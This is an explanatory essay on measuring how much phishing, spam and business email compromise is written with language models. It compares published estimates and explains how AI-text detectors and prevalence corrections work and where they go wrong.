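# Measuring how much real-world phishing is written with language models

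## What is being measured

Phishing is fraud in which an email, text or chat message tricks its recipient into giving up credentials or money, or into running malware. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, attackers have had cheap access to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, and security companies and academics have tried to estimate how much phishing is written with them. Their estimates differ widely. KnowBe4, in its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026), classed 86% of phishing attacks as "AI driven", while Baker and Cartier (2026), in *Phishing Trends Report*, put the share under 5% for most of 2025. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, attributed at least 14% of business email compromise, a kind of targeted fraud, to LLMs.

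KnowBe4 sells security training and email filtering. Baker and Cartier work for Hoxhunt, which competes with KnowBe4 in security training. Hao and Tran did their study with colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda. All three figures could be correct, because each group decided for itself what counts as AI use, which messages form the denominator, and whether to count emails, campaigns or attackers. A campaign is a group of near-identical or related messages that one attacker sends for one purpose. The figures also contain measurement errors.

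### Phishing, spam and business email compromise

Spam is unsolicited bulk email. Much of it is not phishing, since the sender often just wants to sell something.

Business email compromise (BEC) is targeted fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to obtain a payment or data. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the typical case as a request to a senior person, such as the chief financial officer, for a wire transfer. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026), analysts at the security company Fortra describe a gang they call Scripted Sparrow, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching with a forged exchange between the coaching firm and an executive of the target company. The invoice and the forged exchange are the lure, meaning the text or image that persuades the victim to act. Such a lure can work without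 a link, so a count of phishing links may not include it.

Organizations that count phishing differ on whether it includes business email compromise (BEC). KnowBe4 counts BEC as phishing, and in its November 2026 figures BEC made up 51.2% of phishing emails, according to THE Journal's *Cyber Criminals Move Toward More Targeted Phishing Attacks* (2026). The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, defines phishing as the theft of consumers' identity data and account credentials, and covers BEC under a separate heading.

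This is why nobody can turn the model-written share of BEC into a share of all phishing without knowing about the rest of the phishing. Suppose that attackers wrote exactly 14% of BEC emails with a model. In KnowBe4's mix, those emails would make up about 7% of all phishing. The model-written share of all phishing would therefore be about 7% if attackers wrote none of the other phishing with a model, and about 56% if they wrote all of it that way.

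Spam is a worse stand-in for phishing. Hao and colleagues estimated that at least 51% of spam in Barracuda's data for April 2025 was LLM-generated, more than three times their figure for BEC in the same month. The gap is not very surprising, since a bulk sender has more use for thousands of reworded copies than a fraudster sending one careful request to one finance director. Using the spam figure as an estimate for phishing would introduce an error of unknown size and direction.

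### What a model can contribute

In the simplest case, a model writes the whole lure from a short instruction. This text is LLM-generated in the strict sense, and it is probably what most people picture when they hear of AI-written phishing.

Many attackers start from a draft of their own. Cloudflare's *Dispelling the Generative AI fear* describes criminal forums where members encourage one another to write a rough version in their native language and leave the rest to WormGPT, a model sold without the usual safeguards. The result is LLM-assisted, since a person thought up the story and the model supplied the grammar. Hao told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers were mainly using AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, with their strategies unchanged, yet the title of his paper includes "LLM-Generated". The border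 between assisted and generated is blurry because a model that translates a Portuguese draft chooses every English word, although the fraud is entirely the work of the person who wrote the draft.

Attackers can also use a language model to turn one human-written lure into thousands of LLM-assisted emails. Barracuda found spam emails that looked like rewordings of one another, and compared this to A/B testing, in which marketers send out several versions to learn which one works. But variation alone is weak evidence that a model was used. KnowBe4 found "polymorphic" elements, small differences between otherwise near-identical emails, in 67.3% of phishing in early 2026, but a simple script can change a name or an invoice number. Baker and Cartier came across emails in which the attacker's software had left the placeholder "##victimdomain##" unfilled. They took this as a sign of clumsy AI personalisation,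 though ordinary mail-merge software leaves the same trace.

Attackers can use a model for work outside the message, such as coding the fake login page behind the link or writing its text. Security Today's *Scam Sites at Scale* (2024) reports that Netcraft, a company that tracks down fraudulent websites, found numerous scam sites whose text warned visitors about the same fraud the sites were committing. The operators apparently missed the mistake because they could not read the language of their own pages. KnowBe4's account of criminal AI use also includes researching targets before the attacker writes anything, which need not leave any mark on the email.

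OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Barracuda's researchers identified more than a million phishing emails containing hidden harmless text. It says that attackers use language models to scale up this technique, known as text salting, to get past filters. KnowBe4 described a similar use of generated padding inside attachments. A model may have written most of the words in a salted email but none of the words the victim reads. Emails from a group that KnowBe4 calls Tektite Vulture sometimes consist of a single clickable picture, so a program that scores text has nothing to score, whether a person or a model wrote the words in the picture.

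An invented mailbox of 100 phishing emails shows how much the definition matters.

| What the model did | Emails | Fully written by a model | Text written or assisted by a model | Any use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the whole lure | 8 | counted | counted | counted |
| Polished, translated or varied a person's draft | 22 | – | counted | counted |
| Coded the login page or supplied hidden filler | 25 | – | – | counted |
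| Researched the target | 15 | – | – | counted |
| Nothing | 30 | – | – | – |
| **Share** | 100 | **8%** | **30%** | **70%** |

KnowBe4's 86% seems to belong near the right-hand column, since *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (The Register, 2026) describes it as the share of campaigns with "some sort of use of AI". Baker and Cartier's criterion fits none of the columns exactly. They looked for surface signs of AI in the email and on the page behind the link, and left out hidden uses such as reconnaissance. So their figure could miss a good deal of AI use that KnowBe4's definition would include, even if both companies examined the same mail.

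### Who sees which messages

They did not examine the same mail, and the reason lies in the route that a phishing email takes.

A phishing attack begins with an attacker writing a lure, perhaps in a commercial chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot can read the request but usually cannot see whether the attacker sent the result, or to how many people. When the attacker runs a model on their own computer, outsiders cannot see the request either.

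Many emails never get past the recipient's mail server. Servers check the sender's address against shared blocklists, a defence that Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe as long-standing and effective, and can refuse a listed sender before the text of the message arrives. Researchers often have no text to study for those emails.

The next stage is a filter that examines content. The filter's vendor has the full email and can keep a copy. Telemetry, the data that a security product collects from its customers' systems, comes from this stage, as does the archive that Hao and colleagues analysed. Such an archive covers only the vendor's customers, and only the malicious mail that the vendor recognised. Barracuda's customers were mostly in countries where English is widely spoken, which is where a foreign attacker gains most from a model's English. KnowBe4 reported in November 2026 that 41.3%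 of dangerous phishing emails had got past secure email gateways, the filters that many organisations place in front of their mail servers.

Filtering can change the share of LLM-written mail as well as the amount of mail. Suppose attackers send 1,000 phishing emails, 300 of them LLM-written, and a filter stops 90% of the LLM-written emails and 60% of the human-written ones. It catches 690 emails, of which 39% are LLM-written, and lets through 310, of which 10% are. If the two catch rates were swapped, 22% of the caught mail and 63% of the delivered mail would be LLM-written. The share among all the emails sent is 30% in both cases. Researchers studying caught mail would therefore report a very different percentage from researchers studying delivered mail, even if neither made a mistake.

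Barracuda thinks the cleaner, more formal prose of LLM-written email probably helps it get past filters. Baker and Cartier's account of 2025 suggests the opposite. They wrote that the malicious mail reaching filters had multiplied since ChatGPT's release, but that only a small amount of AI phishing got into inboxes. Both explanations were made after the fact, and deciding between them would require comparing caught and missed emails from the same stream.

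An email that reaches the inbox may be recorded only if the recipient reports it. Hoxhunt's figures come from emails that passed the filters and that employees then reported. Nobody reports a lure that fools every recipient, so data of this kind may well contain too few of the most convincing messages. Reporting also depends on users' training and skill, and Baker and Cartier list differences in these among the likely reasons malicious mail looks different at Google's customers and at Microsoft's.

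APWG also depends on reports, which come from its member companies and from members of the public who forward suspicious emails. Some mail systems now block these forwarded emails because they classify them as harmful, and APWG warns that this can reduce the number of reports it receives. It counted 81,710 phishing email campaigns in the third quarter of 2025, 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and 83,951 in the second. Some of that variation may come from blocked reports rather than from changes in what attackers sent.

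The last stage is takedown, when a host, registrar, platform or court order removes a phishing site or account. The people who do this work see web pages and domain names, but may never see the email that led victims there. Police see the cases that victims noticed and reported. Together, these two groups know much more about phishing sites and stolen money than about who or what wrote the lures. Takedown teams are especially likely to miss BEC. Gift card requests were the most common BEC scam in Fortra's data for the second quarter of 2026, at 54%, and an email that asks an employee to buy gift cards leaves no fake login page to remove.

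### Emails, campaigns and attackers

Two people can get different percentages from the same messages if they count different things. For the second quarter of 2026, APWG counted about 1.07 million phishing sites, which it also calls "attacks", and 83,951 email campaigns, which it told apart by subject line. Microsoft detected more than two billion phishing threats a month over the same period, according to KnowBe4's *月20億件のフィッシング*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's data.

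The share of phishing written with language models can change by a large factor depending on whether emails, campaigns or attackers are counted. KnowBe4's report lists five prolific attackers in the first quarter of 2026, who together sent 140,336 emails in 1,337 campaigns. The group KnowBe4 calls Laterite Magpie sent 29,859 emails in 78 campaigns, while Tektite Vulture sent 28,491 emails in 461 campaigns. If only Laterite Magpie wrote its lures with a model, the LLM-written share would be 21% of emails, 6% of campaigns and 20% of attackers. If only Tektite Vulture did, the share would be 20% of emails, 34% of campaigns and 20% of attackers.

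Each unit suits a different question. Counting emails shows what an employee is likely to find in the inbox. Counting attackers shows how far the technology has spread among criminals, but this is much harder because the analyst has to work out who is behind each message. Campaigns lie in between, and their number depends heavily on how the analyst groups messages. Grouping is harder when models reword every copy, because an analyst who sorts by subject line, as APWG does, may split one campaign into hundreds.

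The unit can also change when people repeat a figure. KnowBe4 gave its 86% as a share of "phishing attacks", and The Register reported it as a share of campaigns. One BEC campaign in Microsoft's data targeted 42,000 companies in under three hours. It would add one to a count of campaigns but at least 42,000 to a count of emails, if every company received a message.

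## How AI-text detectors work, and how to turn their flags into an estimate

Emails carry no reliable record of who or what wrote them, so analysts have to infer from the wording how much of an archive is LLM-written. The usual tool is an AI-text detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to have come from a language model. The analyst chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it.

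Counting a detector's flags does not give prevalence, the share of emails that a model wrote. Suppose a model wrote 20 of 1,000 phishing emails, and a detector catches 80% of LLM-written emails but wrongly flags 3% of human-written ones. It will flag 16 emails correctly and about 29 by mistake, so the flagged share is 4.5% when the true share is 2%. Analysts can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates, but measuring those rates on phishing emails is most of the difficulty.

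### Three kinds of detector

The most direct approach is to train a classifier. Researchers collect texts known to be written by people, prompt a language model to produce similar ones, and train a program on the labeled texts to tell the two groups apart. They then test it on texts held back from training. Some classifiers only weigh the words in a message, while others adapt an existing language model, such as Google's BERT. *How ChatGPT Upended Email*, by the email security company Mimecast, applies this approach to email. The company's data included 70,000 human-written emails from its own systems and 17,000 synthetic ones. It wanted to know how common AI writing had become in email generally, and did not try to identify malicious messages.

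A classifier trained to tell model-written emails from human-written ones learns whatever separates its two training sets, which may not be authorship. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers had models write phishing emails based on people's social media posts, and compared them with real phishing emails from APWG. Automated judges found personalisation in 92% of the emails that a GPT model wrote and in 8.6% of the APWG emails. A classifier trained on those two sets might learn to recognise personal details. It would then flag a well-researched email that a fraudster wrote without a model.

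Trained classifiers tend to do badly on subjects and models missing from their training data (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, *Fast-DetectGPT*, 2023). OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, 2024).

*Raidar* (Mao, Vondrick and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model asked to polish a text changed human writing more than LLM writing, presumably because LLM writing already follows the patterns the model would produce. The paper's detector, RAIDAR, sends the text to a model with an instruction such as "Help me polish this" and counts the fewest single-character changes that turn the original into the new version. Dividing that count by the length of the longer version and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. If a 200-character email comes back at the same length with 60 changes,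 the similarity is 0.70. With 10 changes it is 0.95, which points towards a machine author. RAIDAR repeats this with several instructions and passes the scores to a small classifier trained on labelled examples to separate human from LLM text. The analyst needs only the model's text output, and the rewriting model need not be the one the attacker used.

Mao and colleagues reported their results as F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of LLM-written texts that the detector catches. RAIDAR scored 95 out of 100 on computer code, 88 on Yelp reviews and 82 on abstracts of research papers, but only 65 on student essays and 60 on news. If half the texts in a test are machine-written, a program that flagged everything would score 67, which is higher than RAIDAR's scores on essays and news. F1 is also awkward for estimating prevalence because it merges two error rates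 that the correction needs separately.

The third family tests probability. Bao and colleagues built Fast-DetectGPT as a faster version of an earlier detector of this kind, DetectGPT. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and leans towards tokens that it rates as probable. People choose words for what they mean, so their choices should show less of this tendency. Fast-DetectGPT runs the text through a language model and records how probable the model rates each token that is actually there. At every position it also draws alternative tokens from the model's own predictions, 10,000 of them by default, leaving the preceding words as they are. The score is:

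score = (log-probability of the actual text − average log-probability of the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

The method compares a text with its alternatives because some passages are predictable whoever writes them. In Bao and colleagues' tests, human texts scored around 0 and machine texts around 3. The method requires no training on labelled examples, though someone still has to set the threshold. It works best when the scoring model also wrote the text. Phishing analysts rarely know which model an attacker used, so they have to score with a substitute.

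With a substitute model, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of stories written by ChatGPT while wrongly flagging 1% of human stories. When Bao and colleagues allowed it to wrongly flag 10% of human stories, it caught 98%. It caught 89% of GPT-4's stories while wrongly flagging just under 10% of human ones. These rates describe 2023 models writing fiction, so they would be poor inputs for a calculation about phishing in 2026.

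### From flags to prevalence

A detector's sensitivity is the share of LLM-written texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, as the ChatGPT figures above illustrate.

Suppose an archive has some unknown prevalence. The flags come from two places: LLM-written emails that the detector catches, and human-written emails that it gets wrong. So:

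flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

flagged share = false-positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

and therefore:

**prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

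Suppose a detector flags 15% of the phishing emails in a hypothetical archive. If its false-positive rate is 3% and its sensitivity is 80%, the estimated share of LLM-written emails is (0.15 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 15.6%. In 1,000 emails, about 156 would be LLM-written, and the detector would catch 125 of them. It would also wrongly flag 25 of the other 844, for a total of 150 flags, which matches the 15% flag rate.

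The estimate is close to the raw 15% because the missed emails and the wrong flags happen to nearly cancel out, which won't always be the case. In every row below, the flagged share is 15% and only the assumed error rates differ.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80% | 15.6% |
| 8% | 80% | 9.7% |
| 3% | 60% | 21.1% |
| 3% | 100% (assumed) | 12.4% |
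| 8% | 100% (assumed) | 7.6% |

Researchers who do not know the detector's sensitivity can assume that it is 100%. This makes the denominator as large as possible, so the resulting estimate, 12.4% here, is a lower bound, but only if the false-positive rate is right. If the detector actually flags 8% of today's human-written mail and its sensitivity is 80%, the true figure is 9.7%, which is below that bound. A published "at least" figure therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers know the false-positive rate.

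Sampling error is a smaller problem. With the false-positive rate fixed at 3% and sensitivity at 80%, a random sample of 1,000 emails would put the estimate between roughly 12.7% and 18.4%. A sample of 100,000 would narrow that to about ±0.3 points. A larger sample doesn't correct a wrong error rate, though, so even vendors with enormous archives can produce precise but wrong estimates. A weak detector also magnifies errors in the flagged share. One extra point of flagged share adds 1.3 points to the estimate at 80% sensitivity, but would add 3.7 at 30%.

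The formula treats every email as either human-written or LLM-written, but many phishing emails are a mix of both. In the invented mailbox from earlier, a model wrote 8 of 100 lures outright and polished, translated or varied another 22. Suppose a detector reads only the visible lure and flags 90% of the fully generated texts, 30% of the assisted ones and 3% of the rest. It will flag 15.9% of the mailbox. An analyst who measured sensitivity on fully generated texts would put 90% into the formula and get 14.8%. This estimate falls between the 8% that a model wrote outright and the 30% that a model wrote or assisted. What it means depends on how attackers use the tools, so two studies that report the same percentage may have found quite different things.

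Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate on emails from before ChatGPT, as Hao and colleagues did, because people almost certainly wrote them. Sensitivity is harder to measure. Researchers usually generate phishing emails with a model and check what share the detector catches, so the estimate depends on how well they guess which models and prompts attackers use.

### Estimating the whole archive at once

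It is possible to estimate the share of phishing emails written with language models without classifying each email. Liang and colleagues, a Stanford-led group, developed a method for doing this with peer reviews of scientific papers. After ChatGPT's release, the word "meticulous" became almost 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence of the reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and "commendable" almost 10 times as likely. One use of "commendable" doesn't show that a reviewer used a language model, but the change in frequency across thousands of reviews is evidence that some reviewers did.

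As an invented example, suppose people use "commendable" in 1% of their sentences and a language model uses it in 11%. If the word appears in 2% of the sentences in a new collection, the correction formula estimates the LLM-written share as (2 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 10%. The word is a very poor detector, with 11% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, but it becomes useful because the collection is large.

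Liang and colleagues did this with all the adjectives at once. They took reviews from 2018 to 2022 as human text, then gave a model the reviewing instructions and the papers and had it write reviews of its own. For every adjective they counted the share of sentences containing it in each set. These counts give any new sentence two probabilities: P, if a person wrote it, and Q, if a model did. To get P, they multiply the human frequency of each adjective that is present by the chance of absence for each one that is not, and likewise for Q with the model's frequencies. If a share α of all sentences came from a model, the probability of seeing a given sentence is

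(1 − α) × P + α × Q

and the estimate is the α that makes the whole collection most probable.

The method was tested on mixtures of human and LLM-written reviews, with the LLM-written share ranging from none to 25%. The estimates were off by less than 1.8 percentage points on ICLR reviews and less than 2.4 on reviews from other conferences, compared with 6.2 and 11.2 for the best ordinary detector tested. On real reviews, the estimated LLM-written share at ICLR rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% after it, while reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant change.

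The closest application of this approach to phishing is a study of complaints that ordinary people sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about banks and lenders. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 complaints. They estimated an LLM share of 1.5% before ChatGPT, which they treat as false positives, and 17.7% by August 2024. In their tests on known mixtures, the method always read slightly high, estimating 1.8% for a mixture with no LLM text and 17.1% for one with 15%. A reading of 17.7% therefore corresponds to a true share of a little under 16%. They still describe their figures as a lower bound, because the method cannot reliably recognise LLM text that people have edited heavily or that imitates human writing very well. They do not estimate how much text it misses for these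 reasons.

Their other collections were press releases and job advertisements, so none of this concerns malicious mail. Hao and colleagues' estimates for spam and BEC rest on detectors that score individual emails, and a corpus-level estimate for phishing does not seem to exist yet. One would be a useful check because it would fail in different ways from the detectors. Corpus-level estimation assumes that the human reference texts resemble the human part of the archive, that the model-written ones resemble what attackers' models produce, that the texts are independent of one another, and that word frequencies do not change for reasons other than model use.

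One variant needs no LLM reference texts. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word, extended the trend from 2000 to 2022, and looked for words whose share was far above it in 2024 and 2025. It dropped content words such as "environmental" and kept 122 style words, a class that includes "enhance". The surplus gives a lower bound on prevalence because, as *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) explains, each surplus use must be in an abstract that a model has processed.

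This reasoning is contested even for scientific writing. The Korean study cites Topaz and Bahl, who argue that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of prevalence. It also cites an analysis of 1.19 million full papers that found LLM vocabulary in 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025. A paper can show such vocabulary because a model wrote or edited one paragraph, so the 89% does not show that models wrote most of the text in those papers.

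The reasoning looks even weaker for phishing, because attackers switch pretexts within weeks, while scientific prose changes slowly. A wave of fake invoices would raise the frequency of "outstanding" and "kindly", and a single human-written template, sent often enough, could create a surplus by itself. Analysts would first have to remove duplicates and choose words that do not depend on the pretext, and I expect few words would remain after both steps.

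### How phishing text affects the error rates

Phishing emails are short. The test emails in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) averaged 42.8 words after numbers and common words were removed. One email printed in the paper, a fake notice of an Expedia charge, is about 25 words long. On even shorter text, Yelp reviews of about ten words, RAIDAR's F1 was 74, not far above the 67 a program would get by flagging everything in an evenly split test.

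Fast-DetectGPT gives short LLM-written texts lower scores than long ones because the numerator of its score grows in proportion to the number of words, while the standard deviation in the denominator grows only with the square root. A text a quarter as long gets about half the score, even if the same model wrote it in the same style. Suppose, for simplicity, that scores have a standard deviation of 1 around their averages. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of human texts. It catches 75% of LLM-written texts that average 3, but only 20% of shorter ones that average 1.5. If a model wrote 30% of an archive of short emails, the detector would flag 6.7% of the archive. An analyst who corrected that figure using the 75% detection rate measured on longer texts would report a prevalence of 7.7%.

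Leaving out short messages avoids this error, but the estimate then covers only long emails. Few text-message scams may be long enough to include. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile scam messages collected from Reddit, reports that its researchers could neither tell human-written messages from LLM-written ones nor quantify the influence of LLMs.

Reused templates cause a different kind of error. If 1,000 of 10,000 human-written emails are copies of one template and the detector misjudges it, the flagged share rises by ten percentage points. A false-positive rate measured on varied mail does not reflect this risk. A template that appears in both the training and test sets also makes a classifier look more accurate than it is. Removing duplicates helps with both problems, but the result is then closer to a count of campaigns than of emails. A lure that a model wrote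 in 2023 still counts as LLM-written if a criminal resends it in 2026, so the share in a given month does not show how many attackers were using a model that month.

Light editing by a model mostly goes undetected. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar in human reviews, their corpus-level estimate barely changed. When they had a model expand an outline into a full review, the estimate closely matched the true share. Such an estimate would therefore probably count phishing emails that a model wrote from an attacker's main points, but not emails it only proofread. Neither test covered translated text, which would probably be counted too. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* treats it as established that detectors that judge single texts are unreliable on edited and paraphrased text.

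Many phishing authors are not native speakers of English, which can cause detector errors in either direction. Bao and colleagues warn that detectors based on language models may wrongly flag more text by non-native writers. A likely reason is that people with a smaller vocabulary choose common words, which a language model rates as probable. Misspellings have the opposite effect. The Expedia email contains "settlment" and "apayment", which a model would rate as very improbable, so a probability test would tend to count them as evidence of a human author. Kulal and colleagues correct spelling and split run-together words before their program analyzes an email. This makes sense for the phishing filter they built, but it would erase evidence that an authorship detector needs.

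Text salting, the hidden padding that OECD describes, can mislead a detector. If the analyst extracts all the text, generated padding may make a human-written lure look LLM-written, and the detector may miss an LLM-written lure padded with passages copied from elsewhere. Extracting only the visible text fixes this, but studies then need to report which text they scored.

A false-positive rate from 2022 may also be out of date, because people's emails change. Nobody can collect a fresh set of human-written phishing to check it, since, as *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* acknowledges, phishing from 2023 onward may already include AI-assisted text. *CyberCane* (2026) tested phishing filters set to allow false alarms on 1% of legitimate mail. When the legitimate mail in the test came from the same source as in training, no filter exceeded 1.2%, even though the phishing had switched from human to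 LLM authors. The larger overruns elsewhere in the study came from a change in the legitimate mail. These filters look for phishing, not machine authorship, so their numbers don't carry over to authorship detectors. But authorship detectors probably have the same weakness, since their false-positive rates depend on the human-written mail they meet. Even the corpus-level method, which Liang and colleagues refitted for each kind of text in 2025, gave readings of 1.5% for complaints and 2–3% for press releases written before ChatGPT.

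A detector's sensitivity can change when attackers switch to newer models. In tests from 2024, RAIDAR's F1 on abstracts written by GPT-3.5 fell from 82 to 49 when Mao and colleagues trained it only on text from other models, and its F1 on Yelp reviews fell from 88 to 71. Some combinations showed no loss, and the loss on code was small, but an analyst can't tell in advance which case applies to an attacker's model.

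This can distort a trend as well as a single estimate. Suppose prevalence rises from 20% to 33% over two years while newer models cut a detector's sensitivity from 80% to 50%, with false positives steady at 3%. The detector flags 18.4% of emails at the start and 18.5% at the end, so an analyst who never rechecked sensitivity would conclude that attackers' use of LLMs had levelled off. Liang and colleagues faced this problem with real data when their estimates flattened after late 2023. They could not tell whether people had stopped taking up LLMs or the models' writing had become harder to recognise.

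## Detector studies of email archives

The figures of 51% for spam and 14% for BEC come from a study by Hao and colleagues, published in the proceedings of the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. It is the most careful attempt so far to run AI-text detectors on a real archive of malicious email. Wang calls it the first academic work to quantify AI's role in spam and phishing, and no other academic team appears to have published a comparable measurement since.

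### Barracuda's archive

Hao and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They measured false positives on emails from the first ten months, before ChatGPT's release, assuming that none were written with language models. A few spammers may have used earlier models in those months, which would make the measured false-positive rate slightly too high and the later estimates slightly too low.

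Hao and colleagues also calibrated three existing detection methods for sensitivity, using a varied set of emails they generated with LLMs. All three showed attackers' use of LLMs rising steadily after ChatGPT's release, especially in spam. Detectors with different error rates can show the same trend and still give quite different percentages for the same month. The team took its headline figures, both minimums for April 2025, from the method it found most precise.

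Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* describes an AI-generated share of spam that climbed continually from November 2022 to early 2024, shot up in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July 2024. The BEC share, by contrast, spiked at just over a tenth in July 2023 and was only three or four percentage points higher 21 months later. The 51% figure for spam covers a single month, and because the share had been fluctuating for most of a year, the figure for a neighbouring month might have been noticeably different.

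The jump in March 2024 is hard to interpret. Because the study counts emails, one or two very large senders could have caused it by switching to a model. Barracuda could also have caused it by updating its filter and beginning to catch a kind of spam it had been missing. Neither explanation fits the long, steady climb before March 2024 very well, so that climb is better evidence that more senders began using models.

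The archive ends in April 2025, but people were still repeating its figures a year later. Barracuda (2026), for example, refers readers to an *MIT Technology Review* article that uses them. Models have become much cheaper and better since April 2025, so the current share could well be higher, but nobody has published an update from the same archive.

### How firm the lower bound is

Hao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and their choice of detector explains why. A precise detector is nearly always right when it flags an email, but it usually misses the LLM-written emails that look most human. A share calculated from its flags therefore excludes those emails, and probably also many that a model only proofread.

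The bound also depends on the 2022 false-positive rate still holding in 2025. The table shows how the bound changes if it doesn't, treating the published figures as raw shares of emails flagged and assuming 100% sensitivity.

| True false-positive rate in 2025 | Spam (51% flagged) | BEC (14% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 14% |
| 2% | 50% | 12% |
| 5% | 48% | 9% |
| 10% | 46% | 4% |

Barracuda's data suggest that attackers wrote about half of its spam and a seventh of its BEC emails with LLMs. If the detector wrongly flagged one human-written email in ten, the spam estimate would still be almost half, but the BEC estimate would fall by more than two thirds. The spam estimate is therefore much more reliable.

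There is some evidence that malicious mail has changed since 2022 for reasons unrelated to LLMs, which could have shifted the false-positive rate. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared recent phishing with an older public collection. Fake notices about the victim's account used to contain words such as "mailbox" and "server", and now more often mention cloud storage, photos and deleted files. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of fake invoices asking victims to click a link fell from 54.1% to 33.6%, and calling or texting a number became the most common request. This study covers phishing, while Hao and colleagues studied spam and BEC, so the comparison is loose.

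The gap between spam and BEC may be partly an effect of the detector, because fraudsters often open a BEC exchange with a line or two, and detectors do worse on short text. If attackers wrote the same share of both with LLMs, the detector would have to catch LLM-written BEC at only about 27% of the rate for LLM-written spam to produce the figures of 14% for BEC and 51% for spam. In the simplified example from the previous section, cutting a text to a quarter of its length had about this effect, lowering the detection rate from 75% to 20%. The usual reading of the gap is that attackers use AI more for mass mailing than for targeted fraud. Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers* gives this explanation, and Greenberg suggests that targeted attacks may still need a human touch.

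That coincidence doesn't show that the gap is an artefact, because Hao and colleagues may have used a detector that works better on short text than the one in the example. Comparing spam and BEC emails of the same length would largely settle whether it is.

### What the archive leaves out

The archive holds only the unwanted mail that Barracuda caught for its customers, but Barracuda generalized to everyone's mail when it wrote that an LLM had probably written most of the emails in the average junk folder. A personal Gmail account receives mail from different senders, through Google's own filters, and the study does not show that the share of LLM-written mail there is the same. The study is also a poor guide to mail in languages other than English.

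Hao and colleagues' headline results cover spam and BEC. For anyone interested in phishing, the most important omission is credential phishing, in which a fake notice sends the victim to a fake login page. Neither Barracuda's summary nor Columbia's announcement gives the share of credential phishing written with language models, although Wang describes the work as covering "spam and phishing attacks" and Greenberg applies the 51% to all malicious and spam email.

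The share of credential phishing written with LLMs may not lie between 14% and 51%. Many credential lures imitate automated messages from well-known companies, and an attacker can copy a genuine one, such as a password-reset notice, without using a model. This would put the share of LLM-written lures below what the spam figure suggests. Detectors would also struggle with such copies because they would be measuring the company's style. If the company's staff drafted the original notice with ChatGPT, a detector might flag the copy as LLM-written even though the attacker never used a model.

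But an attacker who invents a pretext for a particular employer, or who writes to people in a language he doesn't speak, gains as much from a model as a spammer does. Credential phishing probably includes both types, in unknown proportions.

### Polishing and reworded copies

Hao and colleagues also found that the emails their detectors attributed to LLMs were more polished than the rest. Hao told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers were mainly trying to evade spam filters and remove errors.

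The detection method itself produces some of this difference. A detector that responds to smooth, formal prose will put smooth, formal emails in the LLM group whoever wrote them, so that group would look more polished even if attackers had never used a model to polish their emails. The text also can't show the author's motive. An error-free email may get past a filter more easily even if its author wasn't thinking about the filter.

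The finding about urgency is less exposed to this problem. Phrases that press the reader to act at once were about as common in the LLM emails as in the human ones, and nothing obvious in the detectors would have made the two groups look equally urgent. This supports Hao's view that attackers had kept their old tactics, at least from 2022 to 2025.

The reworded spam emails that Barracuda found are the strongest textual evidence of language model use, because a script that only changes names or invoice numbers wouldn't produce them. Older "spinning" software, which swaps in synonyms, could produce similar emails, but they would usually be clumsier. When every version reads naturally, a language model is the simplest explanation.

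The 51% is a share of emails, so the share of spammers who use models could be well below half if those who use models send more email than other spammers, or well above half if they send less.

Asaf Cidon, one of the study's senior researchers, told Shein that LLM-written spam was not a reason to worry as long as it remained text. He was more concerned that cheap voice cloning would make impersonation much more effective. A detector study of email text would not detect voice cloning.

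### Mimecast's sample of mixed mail

Mimecast asked its own threat researchers how common AI was in phishing emails, and they could not put a number on it. Its data scientists then trained the classifier described in the previous section. The synthetic emails in its training data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Cohere's Command R+, AI21's Jamba Instruct and Meta's Llama 3.

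The team then sampled 2,000 emails a month from January 2022 to March 2025, 78,000 in all, and ran the classifier on them. It classified up to 10% of a month's emails as AI-written, and the AI-written share rose markedly after ChatGPT's release.

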